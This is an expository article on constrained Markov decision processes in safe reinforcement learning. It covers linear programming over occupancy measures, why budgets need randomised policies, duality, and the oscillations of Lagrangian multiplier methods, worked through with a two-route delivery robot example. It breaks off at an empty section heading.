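# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning, and the recombination of constrained policies

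## Decision processes, policies and task formulas

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do. Its usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the expected total of one or more costs must also stay within a fixed budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the CMDP as the field's prevalent formalism in recent years. A typical CMDP method trains one policy, or rule for choosing actions, for one reward and one set of budgets. Users will eventually want the agent to do something else, and it then matters how much of the old training is still useful. Stating that problem precisely requires some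 decision theory and temporal logic.

### Returns, values and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision maker who acts step by step in an uncertain world. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s and consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. For a robot that delivers parcels inside a shopping centre, a state records where the robot is, what it carries and where the people around it are, and an action is a move. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The outcome is uncertain because wheels may slip and shoppers may step in the way. The reward r(s, a) is a number, here the fee on delivery. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past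 that still matters.

One run through the process produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even when the run never ends. It also gives earlier rewards more weight. In an example with γ = 0.99 from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the next step.

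The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows that policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. An agent that has the Q-function of an optimal policy can act well without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

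These definitions also apply to quantities other than reward. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) extends the return to any function of states and actions. If the function is 1 whenever the agent bumps into a shopper and 0 otherwise, the sum is the expected discounted number of bumps. Cost in a CMDP is a sum of this kind.

A policy is deterministic if it assigns a single action to each situation, and randomised if it assigns probabilities to several. It is stationary, or memoryless, if only the current state affects the choice, and history-dependent if earlier states and actions can also affect it. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that when there are budgets,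 a stationary policy can still be optimal for a given distribution of starting states and a common discount factor, but it may have to be randomised, and the best deterministic policy can be far worse. Engineers have reason to dislike randomised policies, because if what each customer sees on a website is chosen at random, it is hard to explain or answer for any one outcome. The post makes the same objection for self-driving cars.

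Real tasks have far too many states for a table of values, so deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network and improves it by policy gradient steps. The agent runs the current policy, collects trajectories, and uses them to estimate the gradient of the expected return, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the return fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in that direction and starts again. This does not require knowing the transition function. Each sampled step contributes ∇ log π(a | s), the change that makes the action taken more likely, multiplied by a score for how well the action turned out. The observed return is a poor score because it also reflects the luck of everything that came after the action. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the standard remedy, which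 is to replace the observed return with an expected one supplied by a critic, a learned estimate of future reward. The score becomes the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive when the action is better than the policy's average. Constrained methods commonly need more than one critic; Roy and colleagues train an additional one for each cost.

### A limit or a price

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route through a crowded food court or a longer one through an empty service corridor. A delivery earns 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one, because customers pay for speed. The robot bumps into somebody on one in five trips through the food court and never in the corridor. If the operator allows an average of one bump in twenty trips, the best policy takes the short route on a quarter of trips and earns 7 on average. Subtracting a penalty w for each bump also discourages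 collisions, but no value of w singles out this policy. With the penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2w, so the best policy always takes it when w is below 20 and never takes it when w is above 20. At w = 20, both routes are worth 6, and so is every mixture of the two.

The right penalty also depends on the fee. If a fast delivery pays 12, the robot goes through the food court on every trip, even with the penalty of 25 that used to keep it out. A limit of one bump in twenty trips means the same thing at any fee. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives a similar example, a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training. In the constrained version, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

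Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers have no general way to determine, before training, the correct penalty for a safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Roy and colleagues measured how hard it can be to find suitable penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every agent met it and many also performed the main task well. With two requirements, 2 of 49 agents met both and did the main task well. With three, none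 of 343 did. These results come from one navigation task and a coarse grid, and a cleverer search would have done better, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations in such a grid by seven, whatever the task.

Fixed penalties face an objection perhaps more serious than tuning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, that a fixed penalty lets people relax a firm requirement without admitting it. Raising a stated limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning. They confine the argument to non-negotiable requirements and concede that penalties may suit soft preferences better. They also exempt the classical penalty methods, which penalize only the excess over the limit. However, according to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as the squared excess typically matches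 the constrained problem only as its coefficient grows without bound, and large coefficients make gradients noisier and can make the agent overly cautious.

A more basic objection to constraints is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one gives an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues grant that costs need specifying, but answer that costs, like rewards, can be learned from data people supply. They also conjecture that costs will carry over between tasks better than rewards. A reward for assembling one product is of little help with another, but a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible for the cost function, but it does not follow that a policy trained on that cost will also carry over.

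### Tasks as formulas

"And" and "not" have clear meanings for formulas, but it is far from obvious what they should mean for rewards and costs, which are numbers. A labelling function maps each state to the set of basic propositions, or labels, true there, such as "in the food court" or "at the loading bay". *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens it to a set of event detectors. A Boolean formula joins labels by ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) to pick out a set of states, and can be much shorter than a list of the cases it covers. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four labels a, b, c and d can hold in any combination, and a ∧ ¬c covers the four combinations where a is true and c is false.

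A Boolean formula describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic adds operators that describe a whole trajectory:

- F φ, "eventually φ", holds if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ", holds if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds if ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it.

The temporal operators "eventually" and "always" can be defined using "until". "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

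The instruction "reach B while avoiding A, then go to C", where A, B and C label three regions, translates directly to ¬A U (B ∧ F C). This formula requires the robot to stay out of A until a step at which B holds and from which C eventually holds. The English doesn't specify whether the ban on A ends at B, but the formula ends it there, so the robot may cross A on its way from B to C. If the ban should last until C, the formula is ¬A U (B ∧ (¬A U C)). *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) uses this nested pattern for its test tasks. If the robot must never enter A, even after it has finished, the formula is G ¬A ∧ F (B ∧ F C). In the first formula, "until" restricts only the steps before B, so if A and B overlap, the robot may enter both at the same step without violating the formula.

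An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can track progress through such a formula. At each step, it updates its state based on which labels are true. Four states are enough for ¬A U (B ∧ F C).

| Automaton state | Labels true at this step | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | neither A nor B | Start |
| Start | A without B | Failed |
| Start | B without C | B reached |
| Start | B and C | Done |
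| B reached | no C | B reached |
| B reached | C | Done |

The automaton cannot leave the "Done" and "Failed" states once it enters them. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a similar five-state automaton for a robot that must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one. Success on these formulas can be confirmed after finitely many steps. For endless tasks, such as patrolling, researchers use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

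The automaton also serves as memory. A robot in the corridor outside C should go in if it has already been to B and turn away if it has not, so a stationary policy that depends only on the environment state fails at this task. A common solution is to give the policy both the environment state and the automaton state. The policy is then stationary on these pairs and does not need arbitrary dependence on history. This works for a single fixed formula, but a new formula introduces automaton states that the policy was not trained on. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore replace the automaton state with a sequence of Boolean formulas, read off the automaton, that describe the remaining steps. The robot has a reach-avoid task at each automaton state, which means it must reach one set of states without entering another. For example, it must reach B while avoiding A when the automaton is in "Start",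 and then only has to reach C once the automaton is in "B reached".

If the formula is turned back into a reward of 1 on the step into "Done", discounting can make the agent prefer a plan that is less likely to satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.99, a 15-step plan that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.82, while a 40-step plan that never fails scores 0.67. *Skill Machines* (2022) removes this discrepancy by assuming that the environment is deterministic.

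Budgets and formulas differ in a similar way, because a budget on expected cost limits an average, while a single event can make a formula false. Entering A before B makes ¬A U (B ∧ F C) permanently false, which is why Guo and colleagues treat the avoid part as a hard constraint. If a budget allows one bump per twenty trips, a robot that bumps into someone on one trip in twenty stays within it but makes "never bump into anyone" false on that trip.

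Suppose an operator has one policy that reaches B within a budget on bumps and another that reaches C within a budget on battery use. The operator wants the robot to reach B and then C, to reach either one, or to reach B without ever entering A. Can the operator recombine policies learned under constraints using "and", "or", "not" and ordering in time, and still know that the limits hold? Can such policies be used for tasks they weren't trained on?

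## Expected-cost constraints and the exact solution of a CMDP

How an operator can use several constrained policies depends on how a budget affects a single policy. For a small CMDP with a known transition function, linear programming finds the best policy exactly, and the solution shows how the budget changes the agent's behaviour.

### The problem and its origin

A CMDP consists of an MDP, a distribution ρ over starting states, cost functions c₁, …, cₙ and budgets d₁, …, dₙ. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π whose runs start from ρ, and let Cᵢ(π) be the expected discounted total of cost cᵢ. The problem is to

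maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget. Some authors replace the costs with extra rewards whose totals must reach a threshold, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. A budget limits only an average, so constraints that must hold after every history need a different formulation.

Kushwaha and colleagues credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, which is still the basic reference. The problem is older than the book, and much older than its link to safe reinforcement learning. Operations researchers began to solve MDPs by linear programming around 1960, and Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the controller takes each action in each state. A typical application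 was inventory management, where a firm wants low total costs but must keep shortages below some level.

### A linear programme over occupancy measures

A linear programme maximises a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. A CMDP does not look like one at first. Its natural variables are the action probabilities π(a | s), and the chance of reaching a distant state is a product of many of them. The problem becomes linear with a different set of variables, the occupancy measure

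x(s, a) = the sum over t of γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t),

which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Every visit to s with action a earns r(s, a), so J(π) is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. In the same way, Cᵢ(π) is the sum of x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a). Both are linear in x.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The flow constraints express this. For every state s′,

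Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side counts visits to s′. The right side counts starts in s′ and arrivals from every state, including s′ itself, with one more factor of γ because an arrival happens a step later. The complete linear programme is then to choose x so as to

- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to the flow constraint for every state,
- Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every cost, and
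- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

With 100 states, 5 actions and 2 costs, the linear program has 500 variables, 100 flow equations and 2 budget inequalities. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* use this unnormalized x. Many other authors multiply x by 1 − γ so that it sums to 1, and then ρ and the budgets must also be multiplied by 1 − γ.

Once a solver has found the best x, the policy follows by division:

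π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

If three quarters of the discounted visits to a junction end in a left turn, the policy turns left there with probability 3/4. In a state that the agent never visits, the policy can take any action.

This stationary policy reproduces x even if x came from a policy that used the whole history, as Csaba Szepesvári shows in a short proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Let v(s) be the original policy's discounted number of visits to s, and let P_π be the state transition matrix under the stationary policy. The flow constraints are then v = ρ + γ v P_π. For γ below 1 this system has exactly one solution, and the stationary policy's visit counts also satisfy it. The two policies therefore visit every state equally often and have the same reward and costs, so no history-dependent policy can beat the best stationary one, which the linear programme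 finds. The argument requires the reward and all costs to share one discount factor, because the same x is used to calculate all of them.

The programme requires the transition function and one variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot be used for a robot whose states are camera images. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as practical for problems of moderate size and otherwise as proof that an exact solution exists.

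### Two routes and a coin

In a simpler version of the delivery robot example, each trip is a single decision, and the operator charges a cost of 1 for every trip through the food court, whether or not the robot bumps into anyone. The short route gives reward 10 and cost 1, the long route gives reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.5 per trip.

The occupancy measure has two entries, the probabilities x_short and x_long, and the flow constraint only requires them to sum to 1. The linear programme is to maximise 10 x_short + 6 x_long subject to x_short ≤ 0.5. Each unit of probability moved from the long route to the short one adds 4 to the expected reward, so the optimal policy uses the whole budget. It takes each route half the time and is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Of the two deterministic policies, "always short" has cost 1, which exceeds the budget, and "always long" is worth 6. Using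 only deterministic policies therefore loses 2 out of 8, and Szepesvári shows that in other CMDPs the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy.

The coin comes from the geometry of linear programmes. The feasible tables x form a region with flat faces, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at some corner. Without budgets, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A budget cuts through the region and creates new corners partway along the edges. In the example, it cuts the edge between "always long" and "always short" in the middle.

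The same picture limits how much randomness the agent needs. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints other than x ≥ 0, which is one per state plus n. Every state that the agent visits has at least one positive variable, so at most n states can have more than one. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most n states, or at most one if there is a single budget. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same limit for long-run averages, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

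A policy that randomises in only one state may still randomise many times in a run, because it does so on every visit to that state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints also limits the amount of randomisation along any single run. Another option is to randomise only once, by drawing one of at most n + 1 deterministic policies before the run begins and following it throughout.

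In a CMDP these options are all equally good, but an operator may well disagree. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 trips, without discounting. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip crosses the food court about 500 times in nearly every run. A robot that tosses one coin at the start crosses it either 1,000 times or never. A robot that remembers its last trip and alternates between the routes crosses it exactly 500 times without a coin, which might satisfy engineers who object to randomised behaviour. The expected cost is 500 in all three cases.

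The robot's best choice at the junction also depends on how often it gets there. Suppose only a share β of trips offers the choice of routes, the other trips have no cost, and the budget is still 0.5 per trip on average. If β is 0.5 or less, the robot can take the short route whenever it has the choice. If β is 0.8, it can take the short route on 62.5% of those occasions, and if β is 1, on half of them. Szepesvári uses a similar two-state example to show that a CMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no single policy that is best for every distribution of starting states. This is a problem when running one constrained policy after another, because the first policy determines where the second one starts.

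### Prices and the duality gap

A second way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on each cost. Let mᵢ ≥ 0 be the multiplier for cost i, and define the Lagrangian

L(π, m) = J(π) − Σ mᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

With the multipliers fixed, maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with the penalised reward r − Σ mᵢ cᵢ, then adding a constant to its optimal value. The maximum, g(m), is the dual function. For a feasible policy every term Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as J. Therefore g(m) is never below the constrained optimum for any nonnegative multipliers. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimise this upper bound.

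In the two-route example, "always short" gives L = 10 − m(1 − 0.5) = 10 − 0.5m, and "always long" gives L = 6 + 0.5m. Every mixture lies between the two, so

g(m) = max(10 − 0.5m, 6 + 0.5m).

| Multiplier m | Always short | Always long | g(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The minimum is 8, at m = 4. This equals the value from the linear programme, so the duality gap, the difference between the lowest upper bound and the true optimum, is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the optimal reward rises with the budget. For a budget d between 0 and 1, the optimum is 6 + 4d, so increasing the budget by 0.1 raises the reward by 0.4. Beyond d = 1, increasing the budget does not raise the reward, and the multiplier falls to 0.

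If the robot may only use deterministic policies, the dual function stays the same, because at every m some deterministic policy reaches the maximum. But the best feasible value drops to 6, which leaves a gap of 2. The gap in this example is therefore zero only if the robot is allowed to randomise.

For finite CMDPs, zero duality gap follows from the theory of linear programming. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proved a version for countably many states under suitable conditions. Deep reinforcement learning papers usually need the result for continuous states and actions, which Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Their theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy stay strictly below every budget (Slater's condition). It allows policies to use any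 probability distribution over actions in each state. The two-route example meets Slater's condition because "always long" costs 0, which is below the budget of 0.5. A budget of 0 on a nonnegative cost always fails the condition, because no policy can have an expected cost below 0. The theorem therefore does not cover the requirement that something never happen, although linear programming still gives zero gap in that case for finite CMDPs.

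The duality gap is zero even though the expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for passing through two doors in a row. Policy A goes through both, and policy B turns away at any door. Averaging their action probabilities at each door gives a policy that passes each door with probability 1/2 and earns 1/4 on average, which is less than 1/2, the average of A's and B's returns. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that passes the first door with probability 1/2 and always passes the second, because only A ever reaches it. This policy earns 1/2 on average.

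The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses this second kind of average. They take the best policy for one set of budgets and the best policy for another, and average the two occupancy measures. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy meets the averaged budgets and earns the averaged reward. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budgets. Given this concavity and Slater's condition, a standard theorem of convex analysis implies zero duality gap.

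A neural network cannot represent every policy, and the result then becomes approximate. Suppose that for every policy some setting of the network's parameters gives action probabilities that differ by no more than ε in total in any state. Paternain and colleagues prove that the lowest upper bound obtained with the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + M·B) · ε / (1 − γ),

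where B₀ and B are the largest reward and the largest cost per step, and M is the sum of the multipliers for slightly tightened budgets. If B₀ = B = 1, M = 4, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 5, when the largest possible return is 100.

According to the paper, the usual networks do not have a small ε, since most output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve over steering angles, for instance, cannot split its probability between left and right without also assigning probability to steering straight ahead into the obstacle. The theorem also concerns the best parameters, whereas training may stop at a local optimum.

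The same paper includes a small experiment on both problems. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, and the shorter path used a bridge it had to avoid with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the best path exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. They then made the policy coarser by merging neighbouring cells of the grid, and the gap grew. With the coarsest version, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

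### A constraint is not a fixed penalty

Even with zero duality gap, finding the right penalty and training an ordinary agent with it may not solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that this is enough the scalarization fallacy. At m = 4 both routes are worth 6 after the penalty, so they tie, as they did at the critical penalty for bumps. Adding back the constant 4 × 0.5 gives the correct value of 8, but the penalised problem does not single out the policy that takes each route half the time. An agent trained with this penalty may settle on the short route, whose cost is twice the budget.

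This tie occurs whenever the CMDP can only be solved by randomising. For any fixed penalty weight, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum. At the best weight, the randomised solution and some deterministic policy that does not solve the CMDP must therefore both be optimal for the penalised problem, so a fixed penalty can single out the CMDP's solution only when that solution is deterministic.

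Unlike the other policies, the right mixture keeps L at 8 for every m, because its expected cost equals the budget exactly. An adversary who chose the multiplier m to minimize L could raise m against "always short" and lower L without limit. Against "always long", the adversary could set m to 0 and bring L down to 6. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, but only a player who also plays at random gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

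*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that every optimal policy of the CMDP also maximises the penalised reward at the best multipliers, but that a policy that maximises the penalised reward need not be optimal for the CMDP. Its example has three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much as possible in R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability everywhere is optimal and gives each place exactly a third of the time.

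We can replace the two requirements with bonuses for each step in R₁ and R₂, while keeping a reward of 1 for each step in R₀. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. If the larger bonus is above 1, the agent goes to that place and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal. These last bonuses are the optimal Lagrange multipliers, but they contain no information about how to behave. The optimal multiplier in the two-route example is a little more informative, because it at least shows that both routes are worth considering.

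Under the conditions of the theorem, the constrained and penalised problems have the same optimal value, but they need not have the same optimal policies. Because an agent needs a policy, the word "equivalent" needs some care when papers apply it to the two problems. Algorithms that learn the multiplier during training have to handle this tie between policies.

### Can a single reward express a budget?

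A different reward, rather than the original one minus a penalty, might work. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, so such a reward should exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

A reward function cannot express a budget on expected cost, at least if the reward has to rank policies correctly. In the two-route example, the half-and-half policy should rank first, "always long" second, and "always short" last because "always short" breaks the budget. Any reward gives the short route some value a and the long route some value b. The half-and-half policy then gets (a + b)/2, which cannot be higher than both. Making the reward depend on the whole history does not help, because a coin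 toss between two runs still averages their values.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can rank all policies in the same order as an objective built from several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. A constrained objective, which ranks policies by one reward once another has reached a threshold, does not meet this condition except in the trivial cases where all policies meet the threshold, none gets above it, or the two rewards already rank policies identically.

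The result depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy is stationary and deterministic, a suitable reward always exists. For example, the reward could be 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other, though this requires knowing the policy beforehand. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard, under which the reward must also rank imperfect policies, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal one. That seems right for safety, where it matters a good deal whether a nearly optimal policy is slightly slow or slightly over budget.

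Other definitions lead to similar conclusions. Miura (2022), as described by Skalse and Abate, defined a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones, and showed that budgets can separate the two sets in strictly more cases than a single Markovian reward can. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, which include CMDPs. It shows that stationary rewards cannot express all of these goals, although a reward that changes during training can still lead to a solution.

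Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with budget constraints, but that methods for ordinary MDPs remain useful within a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the Lagrange multipliers. A method that combines tasks by combining their rewards therefore cannot treat a constrained task as just another reward.

### The best deterministic policy

Engineers who reject randomised behaviour might accept the loss in reward and look for the best deterministic stationary policy. Finding it is much harder than solving the original CMDP. Even deciding whether any such policy meets the budgets is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

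Szepesvári explains Eugene Feinberg's (2000) proof, which uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network of one-way streets can visit every junction exactly once. Each junction becomes a state, and each street leaving it becomes an action. The agent starts at a junction s₀, and each departure from s₀ counts as 1. A deterministic policy either never returns to s₀ or returns every k steps, so its discounted count is either 1 or 1/(1 − γᵏ). With four junctions and γ = 1/2, the possible counts are 1 for no return, 4/3 for a loop of two junctions, 8/7 for three and 16/15 for four. A deterministic policy can therefore meet two budgets, one requiring a count of at most 16/15 and the other a count of at least 16/15, only if the full round trip exists.

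A randomised policy can reach 16/15 without any such trip, for example by mixing a loop of two with a route that never returns. Randomisation raises the reward and also makes the problem easier to solve, because the linear programme can move smoothly between policies, whereas a search over deterministic policies has to try combinations.

When the costs have different discount factors, the problem can be hard even with randomised policies. A single occupancy measure can no longer express all the costs. Szepesvári cites another theorem of Feinberg's, which shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any feasible policy exists with k states and 2k − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor.

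## Learning the price of cost: Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods, or primal-dual methods, search for the right multiplier while the policy trains. They need no transition function and no table of states, so they suit neural networks. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes them as perhaps the most common algorithms in constrained reinforcement learning. The weakness of these methods is that the tie at the best multiplier can make the policy swing between too much cost and too little. Most later variants try to prevent these swings.

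### The update rule

With one cost, training repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy π on the penalised reward r − m·c, keeping the multiplier m fixed.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost C(π), usually by averaging over recent episodes.
3. Replace m with max(0, m + η(C(π) − d)), where d is the budget and η is a step size.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new multiplier.

The multiplier rises when the policy is over budget, falls when it is under, and never drops below 0. Step 3 is gradient descent on the dual function, whose slope at m is d − C(π) for the policy that is best at m. With several costs, each has its own multiplier and update. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline, uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for step 1. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

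In the two-route example, the short route has reward 10 and cost 1, the long route has reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose step 1 always finds the best route exactly, m starts at 0, and η is 3.

| Round | m | Short route, 10 − m | Long route | Choice | Next m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | short | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 6 | short | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | short | 4.5 |
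| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | long | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | short | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | long | 3 |

From round 3 on, the multiplier alternates between 3 and 4.5 and the robot alternates between the routes. It never reaches the solution, which is to take each route half the time. A smaller step does not help. With η = 0.02, the multiplier ends up within 0.01 of the correct value, 4, but the robot still uses a single route throughout each round, because any deviation from 4 makes one route strictly better.

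### Why the average converges and the last policy may not

The average over all rounds does approach the solution. Each update changes m by η times the difference between that round's cost and the budget. If m never hits the floor at 0, the average cost after K rounds exceeds the budget by the total rise in m divided by ηK. Since m stays bounded, this excess approaches 0 as K grows. In the example, the robot takes the short route in 4 of the first 6 rounds and in 51 of the first 100. After 100 rounds, its average cost is 0.51 and its average reward is 8.04, which is slightly above the constrained optimum of 8 because the average cost is still slightly over budget.

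An operator could use this by saving the policy from every round and drawing one at random before each run. Most convergence proofs concern this mixture policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all those policies takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may break the budget badly. The robot that tosses a single coin before 1,000 trips can break its budget in the same way. Averaging the parameters of the saved networks does not replace the mixture, because the resulting network may not behave like the average of the policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it a difficult problem in itself to find a compact network for the average policy. Practitioners usually deploy the last policy instead, which the proofs for the mixture do not cover.

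Practical training also differs from the table in that step 1 takes only a few gradient steps, so the policy changes gradually. Let p be the probability of the short route. The penalised reward is 6 + (4 − m)p, so gradient ascent raises p while m is below 4 and lowers it while m is above 4. Meanwhile, m rises while p is above 0.5 and falls while p is below it. Suppose the robot starts well over budget. The multiplier climbs past 4 and p begins to fall, but m keeps climbing until p reaches 0.5. By then m is far above 4, so p carries on down and the robot becomes needlessly cautious. If a and b are the learning rates of the policy and the multiplier, then in continuous time

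p″ = −ab(p − 0.5),

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.5 forever.

Stooke and colleagues saw the same oscillations when training simulated robots, with the cost and the multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the oscillations are damped by the curvature of the reward and the cost as functions of the policy's parameters. In the two-route example, both are linear in p, so the oscillations are not damped.

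### Slowing the multiplier down

One remedy is to let the policy adapt almost completely before the multiplier changes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) does this with an algorithm, RCPO, that updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. All step sizes shrink over time, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must go to zero. For example, step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.75 for the policy at round k would satisfy the paper's conditions.

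RCPO also handles limits on quantities such as average motor torque or the probability of a crash. A critic cannot learn these quantities directly because they do not split into an immediate part and a discounted future part. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the critic on the discounted sum of r − m·c as a guide, but update the multiplier with the real constraint. They prove that the algorithm converges to a policy within the budget if every local minimum of the discounted cost is within the budget. A robot with a torque limit may meet this condition, because applying no torque is such a minimum.

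The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one within the budget. Proofs with separate time scales also usually assume that, for each fixed multiplier, the policy converges to a single limit. When the two routes tie, there are many possible limits, and even a policy that keeps up perfectly with a slowly changing multiplier jumps from one route to the other, as in the table.

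Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25%. The same fixed penalty had very different effects on different robots. A penalty of 0.1 left the "swimmer" at 32.8% torque, but it cut the "half-cheetah's" torque to 13.9% and its reward to about zero. RCPO brought the swimmer to 24% and the half-cheetah to 26.7%, and the half-cheetah earned a reward of 1,547. RCPO finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. On one of these, the "walker", an agent with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364, while RCPO used 25.2% and earned only 592. An adaptive multiplier can evidently reduce the reward a lot even where the constraint hardly matters.

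### Making the multiplier react sooner

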